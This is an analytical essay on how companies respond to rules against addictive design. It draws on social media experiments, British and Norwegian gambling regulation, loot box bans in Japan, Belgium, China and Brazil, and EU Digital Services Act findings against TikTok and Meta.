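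From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 31% of their participants' social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems made worse by habit. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The sample wasn't representative of American adults, but weighting it to match them raised the estimate.

The 48 minutes don't measure the effect of any one design, because the limits and payments left infinite scroll and the ranked feeds unchanged. The experiment therefore can't show how much unwanted use would disappear without those features. Removing them might mainly reduce the late-night scrolling that people regret, or mainly the time they enjoy. To find out, researchers would have to remove a feature for some people, keep it for others, and ask both groups how much of their time they wished they had spent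 differently.

Effects on wellbeing are smaller and harder to detect. With the payments, people scored better on a scale of addictive behaviour and reported losing less sleep and using their phones less mindlessly. Overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Most of that gain came from better concentration. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

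Judging from these figures, a trial of one feature would probably show little effect on wellbeing. If removing a feature saves people 10 minutes a day and wellbeing improves in proportion to the time saved, the gain would be about 0.016 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 60,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial that large would be easy for platforms but not for academics recruiting volunteers. A small study that finds no change in wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that a feature ban has failed.

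### Pop-ups, gradual friction and time as a test

A company can interrupt endless scrolling instead of removing it. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of interruption for a week on 104 Android users in Britain and the United States. When someone had scrolled through short videos continuously for 15 minutes, the researchers' app triggered one of the three at random. One was a pop-up that suggested a break, which people could dismiss. The other two grew stronger over three and a half minutes, one by covering the screen with dark spots and the other by making the phone vibrate harder and more often.

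People typically stopped scrolling 7 seconds after the pop-up appeared, compared with 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the spots did. The comparison favours the pop-up because people notice it at once. The study also had no group that scrolled without interruption and didn't measure total daily use, so it can't show whether any of the designs reduced that total. In about one case in seven, people began another long scroll within five minutes.

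The three designs also worked differently for different people. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations, while the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. Highly impulsive people rated the pop-up as more effective than the spots. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that people who struggle to stop benefited from the pop-up but not from either gradual design. They suggest that these people need a clear signal from outside and that gradual designs are too subtle for them.

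The data don't fully support that conclusion. The study had no uninterrupted group, so it can show that a gradual design worked less well than the pop-up, but not that it had no effect. The results for impulsivity also conflict with those for self-control. The pop-up's advantage over the vibrations in stopping time shrank as impulsivity rose, even though impulsive people in the study tended to have low self-control. The finding about self-control and vibrations is more reliable, because it held when the researchers added back participants they had excluded for not experiencing all three designs.

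The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act recommend this kind of friction. The guidelines treat such tools as effective if they "deter minors from spending more time on the platform". Meinhardt and colleagues think this test is too narrow, because a company could pass it with a design that does little for the people most at risk.

Suppose a gradual design leads eight out of ten teenagers to stop scrolling 10 minutes sooner but has no effect on the other two, who scroll until 2 a.m. Average use falls by 8 minutes. A pop-up that cuts use by 30 minutes for each of those two and has no effect on the rest lowers the average by only 6 minutes. A regulator who looked only at the average would prefer the gradual design.

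Time is also a poor measure for people who want to use a product differently. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 users and found that autoplay and recommendations weakened their sense of control most, while search and playlists supported it. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 606 YouTube users about what they wanted to change. About a third of their goals were to watch less, but about half were to watch better videos, such as more educational ones and fewer comedies.

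The researchers then gave 46 people who wanted to change their habits three versions of a YouTube app to use for a week each. One opened with recommendations, one with a search box, and one let users switch between the two. People generally felt more in control and more satisfied with the version that had the switch, and it helped them use YouTube in line with their goals. If success were measured by time spent, someone who used it to watch an hour of programming lessons instead of an hour of comedy would count as a failure.

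Meinhardt and colleagues want audits to report results separately for people with low self-control or high impulsivity, and to include users' own views of the interruption. This seems right, and companies could do it by giving questionnaires to volunteers, without profiling every teenager. Their suggestion that regulators could require low rates of dismissal is less convincing. A company could meet that target by hiding the dismiss button, or by showing the pop-up when people were about to leave anyway. Audits should still measure time spent, because it is much harder to dispute than a survey answer. If a company reported that teenagers liked its new pop-up but were scrolling as late as before, a regulator should be suspicious.

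### What the company would do next

All these experiments share the weakness that the company had no reason to redesign its product when researchers changed a feature or offered a tool. In the earlier example of a company with two features, if an experiment turned off autoplay and left notifications alone, engagement would fall to 4 however the features interacted. A regulator couldn't tell from that result whether engagement would end at 4, 6 or 2 once the company adjusted its notifications.

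Twitter's long comparison comes closest to an answer, since the gap was still large after years of changes to the product. But Twitter kept those users on the chronological feed to measure the gap, so the company had no reason to close it.

The experiments also left most other people's use unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Facebook and Instagram experiment couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post. If every feed became chronological, creators might post more often to stay near the top. Allcott and colleagues note that one person's use makes an app more attractive to others, so a rule that reduced everyone's use might have a larger effect than an experiment on scattered individuals suggests.

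A better trial would assign whole towns at random, so that most friends had the same version of the product, and would let the company respond in some of them. With autoplay as the example and invented results, it could look like this:

| Towns | Autoplay | Rest of the product | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | On | Company updates it as usual | 100 minutes |
| Feature removed | Off | Same updates as the comparison towns | 80 minutes |
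| Feature removed, company responds | Off | Company redesigns it freely for these towns | 92 minutes |

Removing autoplay would cut use by 20 minutes, and redesign would add back 12 of them. A trial would need to last at least a year, because engineers need time to find replacements and habits change slowly. Researchers would also have to measure regret, sleep and total phone use.

The company would know that regulators were watching, which could distort the results. It might avoid designs that would look bad in a report, or work unusually hard to make the ban seem futile. An independent auditor with access to the company's design records and internal targets could reduce this problem but not remove it.

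Few companies would volunteer for such a trial, but a legislature could create something similar by introducing a rule in randomly chosen regions first. California's and New York's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors, due to apply from January 2027, offer a weaker test. If companies kept their existing feeds elsewhere, comparing teenagers in those two states with teenagers in other states could show the combined effect of the rules and the companies' responses, but not how much larger the effect would have been without any redesign.

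## What gambling and video game companies did when design rules arrived

Gambling companies have responded to design rules for more than twenty years, so there is a record of what they do when a rule costs them money. Regulators also collect revenue figures for each type of game, which show how much revenue a rule cost one type and how much moved to another. The record for video game publishers is shorter and less well measured, but most of them sell games without a gambling licence, which puts them in much the same position as social media companies.

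### Betting terminals in Britain

Fixed-odds betting terminals are machines on which people mostly play roulette. They spread through British betting shops from 2001, after a tax change made low-margin games more attractive to bookmakers. Forrest and McHale (2017), in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*, explain that the law on gambling machines didn't clearly cover the terminals at first. In 2003, the regulator avoided a court case by agreeing a code with the bookmakers. The code allowed each shop up to four machines, with a maximum stake of £100, a maximum prize of £500 and at least 20 seconds between plays.

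In April 2015, the government tried to discourage the highest stakes by requiring anyone who wanted to bet more than £50 on a spin to use a verified account or get approval at the counter. Over the next two quarters, players staked £6.2 billion less in bets above £50 than a year earlier, but £5.1 billion more in bets of £40 to £50, according to the *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016) by DCMS, the ministry responsible for gambling. DCMS thought the results were broadly what a successful policy would produce, because players who chose smaller bets might have been exercising more control.

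Forrest and McHale had data up to October 2016 and were less hopeful. They found that bets just under £50 had replaced nearly all the money that people used to stake above that amount. Players made more bets per session, and sessions of over 45 minutes became more common, so the rule probably did little to reduce harm. Players got around the threshold themselves, so bookmakers didn't have to redesign anything.

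The next rule left much less room for that. On Monday 1 April 2019, the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs) fell from £100 to £2. Two days earlier, the Gambling Commission had warned bookmakers not to circumvent the cut (*Regulator warns gambling industry not to circumvent FOBT stake cut*, 2019). Betfred and Paddy Power launched new games that week anyway.

In Betfred's game, two cyclists on a screen raced around a track numbered 1 to 36, and the winning number was the one where the cyclist behind caught the other. Customers could also bet on colours, rows and columns, as in roulette, and could stake up to £500, five times the old limit on the terminals. Paddy Power's game used the same numbers, with a maximum stake of £100. Both companies sold the bets over the counter under the rules for virtual betting, as SBC News' *Winning Post retail games a crime or a mistake* (2019)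 explained, so the limit on machines didn't apply.

On Tuesday, the Commission announced that it had told bookmakers to take down products that undermined the cut. It said it would investigate any others that were "not within the spirit and intention of the new rules", according to BBC News' *Bookmakers pull new games after Gambling Commission warning*. Paddy Power said it had ended its trial within 24 hours. Betfred withdrew the cycling game after talks with the Commission, which also warned a third bookmaker that was about to launch something similar. InterGame's *Paddy Power Betfred pull new products after warning* reported that the Commission had opened an investigation into Paddy Power and Betfred and said it might look into the senior staff responsible.

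With such a quick response, companies gain little from finding a loophole. In the earlier mixtape example, a company that had to withdraw the feature after two days would earn less than 0.1 from research costing 10.

### Where the roulette money went

The stake cut almost eliminated the games it covered, known as category B2. In the year to March 2020, revenue from them fell by 99%, or £1.2 billion, according to the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020). Revenue here means stakes minus winnings, which is the amount players lost. Over the same year, revenue from category B3 games, mainly slots, rose by £435 million. If all that increase came from former roulette players, about 36% of the lost revenue moved to B3.

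Many players wouldn't have had to change machines, because the terminals already offered both kinds of game. B3 games already had a £2 limit before the cut, but they can run eight times as fast. The table shows the effect on someone who bets the maximum as often as the rules allow. It assumes the bookmaker keeps 2.7% of roulette stakes, as on a single-zero wheel, and 10% of slot stakes.

| Game | Maximum stake | Minimum time per play | Total staked in an hour | Average loss in an hour |
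|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 roulette before the cut | £100 | 20 seconds | £18,000 | £486 |
| B2 roulette after the cut | £2 | 20 seconds | £360 | £10 |
| B3 slots | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £2,880 | £288 |

Few people play at that pace for an hour, but the table shows why roulette players who wanted to keep gambling heavily might switch to slots. Before the cut took effect, the Gambling Commission had judged B3 games to be roughly as risky as B2 games with a £100 stake, so the money that moved to B3 didn't go to a safer product.

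Some of the rest may have gone online, where gambling revenue rose by £426 million that year. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *FOBTs* (2022), a blog post critical of the cut, points out that online betting revenue had fallen the year before. The figures don't show whether the new money came from betting-shop customers, but even with the online increase, gambling revenue excluding lotteries fell by about £480 million. Pandemic closures in the last 11 days of the year probably account for about £140 million of that fall, judging by what betting shops, casinos, bingo halls and arcades earned over the rest of the year.

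So the cut probably reduced what people lost overall, though by much less than the 99% fall suggests. Its effect on problem gambling is unclear. Survey estimates fell from 0.5% of adults in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022, but Velvet Glove, Iron Fist notes that the later estimate is based on 11 problem gamblers in a sample of 4,018.

### Removing the machines in Norway

Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in 2001, many of them in supermarkets, shopping centres and bus stations. More than a hundred private companies ran them. The government decided to give a state company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on the machines, and the private companies sued. The case also went to the court of the European Free Trade Association, and the companies lost in Norway's Supreme Court. In July 2006, before the final ruling, the government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes. It removed the machines at the end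 of June 2007.

The replacement machines, called Multix, arrived mainly from 2009, and there were about a fifth as many of them as there had been of the old ones. Players had to identify themselves with a card, and a central server limited their losses. Players could also set lower limits or bar themselves from playing. A player who reached the limit couldn't get around it by making smaller bets or moving to another machine.

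*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used surveys of about 28,000 people to measure changes in overall gambling. The share who had played slot machines in the past year fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013. The share who gambled on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%, and the share who gambled in bingo halls, where similar machines remained, rose from 1.7% to 2.3%.

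Total gambling revenue in Norway also fell by a third, from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines brought in 45% of the 2005 total, or about 5.3 billion, so revenue from other gambling grew by about 1.5 billion. Even if all of that growth came from people switching from slot machines, it replaced only about 28% of the lost slot machine revenue. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell by more than two-thirds, from 2,100 a year to 657.

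Studies that followed individual gamblers disagree somewhat. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), a panel study of 1,293 former machine players, found that they gambled less and had fewer problems after the machines disappeared. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, compared 2007 with 2009 and found no significant change in the number of people with gambling problems who gambled. That comparison would miss any benefit from the 2006 ban on banknotes. It is also possible that removing the machines helped moderate gamblers more than those with the worst problems.

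The improvement didn't last. The share of Norwegians with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems was 5.5% in 2005, 3.0% in 2013 and 4.5% in 2019, though the surveys used different methods. Removing the slot machines couldn't protect people from online gambling, which most gamblers hadn't yet taken up. The share of gamblers who played online rose from 29% in 2015 to 58% in 2019. The University of Bergen lists mobile gambling and more advertising among the possible causes of the increase in risk after 2013.

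Norsk Tipping had also launched online casino games in 2014, with compulsory loss limits, to draw people away from foreign sites. The share of people who played online casino games on any site rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while the share who gambled on foreign sites stayed roughly level. Engebø and colleagues think the state's games kept the foreign sites from growing. That may well be right, but the state's games probably also introduced some people to online slots.

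Finland provides a more recent test of loss limits. Its state gambling company, Veikkaus, cut the number of slot machines from 18,500 to fewer than 10,000. In 2021 it began requiring players to identify themselves, and that September it introduced compulsory loss limits. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* (Marionneau, Selin and colleagues, 2024) found in weekly sales data that total gambling fell, with no lasting shift from machines to Veikkaus's online games. It linked the identification rule and the loss limits each to a fall of about 9 points in an index that set total revenue in January 2019 at 100. Those estimates are uncertain because the pandemic closed the machines several times over the same period. The data also don't include foreign websites.

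### Slower slots online

Britain began to regulate the design of online slots in October 2021. Companies had to make each spin last at least 2.5 seconds, remove autoplay and features that let players speed up the game, and stop celebrating payouts smaller than the stake. They also had to show players how long they had played and how much they had won or lost.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that stakes didn't rise and simultaneous play fell, so players weren't offsetting these rules by betting more per spin or opening two games at once. The Commission also detected no new games designed to get around the rules. The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, according to the law firm Wiggin.

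Total play on online slots still grew. A sample of companies recorded 35.6 billion spins in the six months before the rules and 36.5 billion in the six months after, according to the Gambling Commission's *Displacement to other games*, and revenue from slots kept rising. The rules seem to have made play less intense even as the total increased, but the figures can't show how much play would have grown without them.

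The rules may also have affected companies and players too little for anyone to try to offset them. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that many people already played more slowly than one spin every 2.5 seconds. Some companies had made changes voluntarily before the deadline, and the pandemic was still affecting how people gambled. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that these rules didn't backfire, but weaker evidence that they achieved much.

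From 17 January 2025, the Commission extended design requirements to other online casino games, as Wiggin's *Remote game design changes* describes. Later that year, Britain capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25, six years after it cut stakes on the terminals. Companies haven't always complied. In 2025, the Commission charged Betfred £240,000 over slot games that broke its technical standards, according to SBC News' *Betfred asserts plan in action after 900k Gambling Commission settlement* (2026).

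### Complete gacha in Japan

Japanese mobile games often sell random items through a system called gacha. In "complete gacha", a player who collected a full set of these items also won a rare prize. If a set has ten equally likely items and each draw costs 300 yen, collecting the first five takes about 6.5 draws on average, but the whole set takes about 29, or nearly 8,800 yen. The last item alone takes ten draws on average, because only one draw in ten produces it. A player with nine items has already spent a lot and seems almost finished, which makes it hard to stop.

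In May 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency signalled that it would act against complete gacha. Shares in GREE and DeNA, the two leading mobile game companies, fell by more than 22%, and both companies began removing the feature, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Gree and DeNA phasing out "complete gacha" due to regulatory threat* (2012). Both companies also ran platforms that carried other developers' games. An industry council of six companies, including GREE and DeNA, banned complete gacha from its members' games and from outside developers' games, as Pocket Gamer's *GREE, DeNA and 4 other Japanese social gaming firms outlaw 'complete gacha'* reported.

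The agency declared the practice illegal later that month. According to GamesBeat's *Complete Gacha*, the ban took effect on 1 July and relied on an existing law against "unjustifiable premiums and misleading representation". Companies could therefore comply within weeks, without waiting for new legislation.

But the ban still allowed ordinary gacha. MCV's *Konami to remove controversial mechanic* reported that Konami, another publisher, expected little effect on its sales of virtual goods. Konami had good reason to reassure investors then, so its forecast is weak evidence of what happened to spending. If Konami was right, the rule removed an especially manipulative design without greatly reducing the money companies made from random rewards. Players would still have gained if their spending became easier to control, but companies would have kept most of their incentive to design new kinds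 of gacha.

### Loot boxes in Belgium, China and Brazil

Belgium took a much broader approach. In 2018, its Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them without a licence. Some large publishers complied, including Electronic Arts, which stopped selling the currency that Belgian players used to buy random packs in its FIFA football games.

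*The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes for real money despite the ban. Belgium's justice minister accepted the result. In 2025, *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* found that companies widely advertised such games to Belgian users. A Belgian court also referred a case involving Apple to the EU's Court of Justice that year, but the parties settled.

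The companies ignored the Belgian ban rather than redesigning their games to offset its effects, presumably because they didn't expect prosecution. The ban already covered the games on sale, so its failure gives little reason to think it needed better drafting. The failure does suggest that a ban can hurt the companies that obey it, because players can spend their money on competitors' loot boxes instead.

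From May 2017, China required companies selling loot boxes to publish the odds of winning each item. An audit that Xiao and three colleagues published in 2021 found published odds for nearly all of the top-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes. But only about one game in twenty showed them automatically on the page where players bought the boxes. In the others, players had to look for them, sometimes in places they would be unlikely to check before buying. The rule was meant to inform players before they paid, but companies could comply without doing so.

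In December 2023, China's game regulator proposed a more ambitious rule that would have banned rewards for logging in every day, making a first purchase, or making several purchases in a row, and would have required spending limits. Shares in the game companies Tencent and NetEase fell sharply, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month. China approves individual games before companies can sell them and limits how long minors may play, so its government had ample power over the industry. The draft's withdrawal shows that a government with that power may still decide that the damage from using it would be too great.

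Brazil's law on children's online safety, in force since March 2026, bans loot boxes for minors and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue. Games with loot boxes must carry an 18+ rating (Carcasole, *Brazil’s President Signs Ban On Loot Boxes Aimed at U-18s Into Law*). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the decree that implements the law requires companies to verify players' ages or offer minors a version without loot boxes.

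Two video game companies responded to Brazil's rules in ways that did not require them to redesign a game. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, now has 18+ ratings for its games there (Таран, 2026, *Brazilians under 18 are banned from playing games that contain loot boxes*). Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, stopped selling games to Brazilians through its own online shops, according to the security blog The CyberSec Guru.

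Raising a game's age rating can cost a company less than making a version without loot boxes, especially if the age checks are weak. Suppose minors provide 10% of a game's revenue in Brazil and spend 60% of their money on loot boxes. If the company gives them a version without loot boxes and their other spending stays the same, it loses 6% of its revenue, plus the cost of making and maintaining the second version. If it raises the rating and keeps every minor out, it loses all 10%. But if half of them get past the age check, it loses only 5%, and those children can still buy loot boxes. The effect of Brazil's ban will depend heavily on the age checks, and it is too soon to know how well they work.

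### What separated the rules that held from those that didn't

The less a rule covers, the more easily companies and players can switch to something else. In Britain, someone who could no longer bet £100 on roulette could play fast slots on the same terminal, and in Japan players could keep paying for single random items. A limit on total losses, as in Norway and Finland, is harder to get around because players who bet faster only reach the limit sooner. But it still has to cover every game that people are likely to switch to.

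Belgium's ban was broad but little enforced. By contrast, Britain's Gambling Commission stopped the cycling game almost immediately, without first proving in court that it was illegal. Betfred needed the Commission's licence for its whole business, and one new game wasn't worth risking that. The Commission could therefore enforce the purpose of the stake cut even where the rule's wording might not have applied.

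That power has drawbacks. A company can't always tell from the rules what it may sell, and a regulator could block a harmless product by threatening to take away the company's licence. The power also didn't prevent the shift to B3 slots, which were already legal. To stop that shift, the government would have had to slow those games down or limit losses across all machines, which is closer to what Norway did.

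Norway went furthest by taking over the supply of gambling machines. Private companies could no longer look for a replacement design, and Norsk Tipping, which took their place, answered to the government that wanted people to gamble less. The size of the cut in machines may also matter. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*, a comparison of Italy and Finland, reviews earlier research and concludes that larger cuts work better and that gambling fell most sharply after complete removal.

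A government can sometimes control supply without owning it. GREE and DeNA could remove complete gacha from other developers' games because those developers needed their platforms. Apple distributed all 100 games that Xiao checked in Belgium. Requiring Apple to remove illegal games from its Belgian store might have taken much less work than prosecuting dozens of publishers, many of them abroad.

### Products that need no licence

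Social networks don't need a licence to operate, so regulators can't threaten to revoke one. They usually have to investigate a design and prove a breach while the company keeps using the design. The European Commission's case against Meta was still at the preliminary findings stage in July 2026, whereas Betfred's cycling game lasted only days.

Governments could require large social networks to have licences, but that would be much more intrusive than licensing betting shops. An official who could close a network over its notifications could also threaten to close it over its users' political posts. American courts would almost certainly treat this as a threat to free speech. A narrower power would let regulators suspend a particular feature for a few months while they investigated it, and let the company appeal quickly to a court. This would keep some of the speed of licensing without putting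 the whole service at risk. It would work better for autoplay, which a company can switch off, than for a recommender system that the company changes constantly.

App stores offer some control over the supply of social networks, as they do for games. But most social networks also work in a web browser, so removing one from a store would be less effective than removing a game. Removal would also cut users off from their friends and messages, which makes it a disproportionate response to one bad feature.

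In other ways, social media may be easier to supervise than mobile games. A few companies account for most of the time people spend on it, so a regulator wouldn't have to pursue hundreds of publishers. Those companies also have much more to lose in a large market such as the EU than a small foreign publisher does in Belgium.

A loss limit directly caps the money a gambler loses, but minutes of use are only a rough proxy for harm, so it is harder to decide what to limit outside gambling.

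Regulators could require companies in other industries to report detailed figures, as gambling companies do, without requiring them to hold licences. The Commission could see the shift from roulette to slots within a year because it had revenue figures for each category of game. If social networks had to report time spent on each feature and how many visits began with a notification, a regulator that banned autoplay could see whether notifications were bringing people back more often. The reports wouldn't show why use had changed, but companies would find it much harder to hide a redesign that offset the effect of a rule.

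## Whether social media companies changed the product or added controls

Social networks seldom publish figures on how a safety measure affected use, but a mistake in a court filing revealed some of TikTok's. In October 2024, after an investigation by 14 attorneys general, several American states sued the company, alleging that it had designed its app to addict young people. The states had agreed to keep TikTok's internal documents confidential, but Kentucky redacted them so badly that Kentucky Public Radio could recover the hidden text by copying and pasting it before a judge sealed the complaint.

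A company under legal pressure can change the product itself, for example by turning off autoplay or closing the app at midnight, which affects teenagers even if they do nothing. Or it can add a control that works only if a teenager or parent uses it and sticks to it. If few people do, the company loses very little engagement.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. Teenagers could easily bypass or disable it, so in practice it was a prompt rather than a cap. In TikTok's own experiment, the limit reduced their average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

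Average daily use fell by a minute and a half, or 1.4%. If each teenager who obeyed the prompt saved 50 minutes, that would mean about three in a hundred obeyed it on a typical day.

TikTok doesn't seem to have treated this as a failure. Kentucky alleged that the company judged the feature by three measures, none of which was time spent. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". An executive approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected TikTok's "core metrics", and the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager as saying, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

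TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and that it had introduced the time limits voluntarily. The quotations call for some caution, since the state's lawyers chose them and the public can't read the full documents. "Revisit the design" might not have meant weakening the limit, although it's hard to see why else the company would have wanted to change a limit that worked. The experiment is harder to dismiss, because it measured the prompt's effect directly.

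A time limit can reduce use by more than this. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, adults who could set their own limits cut their use by 16%. Teenagers might have responded less because their limit was chosen for them. But TikTok had reason to expect a prompt to be especially ineffective for minors. Allyn and colleagues found an internal document stating that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time". TikTok also showed videos urging people to take a break, which one executive considered a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

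### Tests of Instagram's Teen Accounts

Meta went further than a prompt in September 2024, when it began moving teenagers on Instagram to Teen Accounts, which were private by default, restricted who could send messages, and muted notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Under-16s needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The private default was a change to the product because it protects teenagers who never open the settings menu. After an hour's use, however, Instagram only sent a notification suggesting that the teenager leave the app.

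Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports an audit of Instagram's Teen Accounts and older safety tools by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay and other groups that campaign for children's safety helped publish the report. In March, June and July 2025, the testers tried 47 of the 53 safety features on a list Meta had published. They set up accounts for invented teenagers, supervising parents and people trying to contact children, then acted out the situation each feature was meant for. They tested the teenagers' accounts when new and again after two weeks.

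Testers rated 30 of the 47 Instagram features red, meaning that the feature didn't work or no longer existed. Nine others reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Of the seven features meant to limit time on Instagram, five were rated red and two worked well. Meta had promised to nudge teenagers who spent more than ten minutes on parts of the app late at night, but the testers could not trigger the nudge. They also found no trace of Take a Break, a reminder Meta had promoted heavily. A teenager who wanted fewer notifications had to go through 50 switches on ten screens.

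Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive, and called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to SA Observer. Because Meta's list was a collection of announcements, some of them years old, the testers counted discontinued features as failures. The share of *current* features that fail may therefore be lower than 64%. Another reason for caution is that Fairplay campaigns for laws against such designs, but a reader can check most of the individual findings, such as whether a nudge appears at midnight, by opening the app.

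A second audit covered more companies. Researchers at the Cybersafety Research Center, also run by New York University and Northeastern, tested 86 features on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that only 35 both worked as described and were realistic for children to find and use. The failure rate was 50% on TikTok, 66% on Instagram and 73% on Snapchat. On Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, users could snooze the prompt to take a break and then return to the feed.

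Meta called this report "fundamentally flawed" and argued that some features had not appeared because nothing had triggered them. Meta and YouTube also pointed out that children can't dismiss time limits set by their parents, and the researchers had left out parental controls. This is a fair objection to using the audit to judge everything the companies offer, but parental limits don't help children whose parents never set them.

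Both audits tested whether features worked, not whether they changed how people used the apps. Even if all 86 features had passed, we wouldn't know whether teenagers were spending less time on the apps. The TikTok prompt appeared when it was supposed to and still made almost no difference to time spent.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

European law requires such measures to be effective. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, doesn't ban autoplay or infinite scroll. Instead, Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The articles don't mention addictive design, but the preamble refers to interfaces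 that may stimulate "behavioural addictions".

Each company describes its own risks and chooses its own remedies, and the European Commission then has to show that the company did so inadequately. This lets a company barely mention the problem in its report.

Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* compares the reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok produced from 2023 to 2025. Meta did not list wellbeing as a separate risk because it considered wellbeing relevant to every risk. As a result, no part of Meta's reports dealt with how its designs prolong use or what the company was doing about it.

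TikTok's reports changed more. In 2023, the company listed ten risks, none of them about excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened a formal investigation, it added a category that included "online well-being". Its remedies included information about well-being, a youth council, and the same 60-minute setting that had reduced use by a minute and a half in TikTok's own experiment. In 2025, TikTok renamed the category and added specialised teams, but left the remedies mostly unchanged. Isola concludes that the companies' compliance often looks "largely symbolic".

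TikTok's evidence for its remedies was weak too. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok's 2025 report measured tools for users by how many people had adopted them. If a million teenagers turned on a reminder and all of them snoozed it, TikTok could report a million adoptions even though the reminder had no effect. Comparing those teenagers with others wouldn't reliably show the effect either, because the ones who turn on reminders may have used the app less to begin with.

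TikTok also rated the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It based the lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetitive feeds, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that the rules allow. Isola points out that removal figures can't show whether someone still gets five videos in a row on the same sad theme.

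### The findings against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission thought that constant new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. It also accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

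The Commission rejected TikTok's existing controls for reasons consistent with the Kentucky documents. It said that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools, which added little friction, and that parental controls required time and skill from parents. It told TikTok to change "the basic design of its service", for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

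The case against Meta followed on 10 July. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that it also concerned infinite scroll and autoplay, and that the Commission thought Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health. The Commission was more specific this time and wanted both features off by default.

These findings are provisional. Each company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. More than two years after the investigations began, the Commission had not ordered either company to remove a feature from its main app. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reported five preliminary findings against TikTok by November and no far-reaching consequences for the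 company.

How much the Commission may demand is also disputed. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the Commission can legitimately force a platform to redesign itself if that might destroy much of the platform's value to creators and advertisers. EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business, and any restriction on that freedom has to be proportionate. Isola recounts that the Commission rejected a similar defence in a 2025 decision about X's blue verification badges, because changing the badges didn't undermine the essence of X's business. TikTok could argue more plausibly that an endless personalised feed is the essence of its business. But if a business depends on a design that makes people lose control, that is hardly a reason to leave the design alone.

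### TikTok's recommender system

On 6 November 2026, the Commission found, again provisionally, that TikTok had failed to assess and prevent "rabbit holes" in its feed, where someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Officials described the case as the first to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

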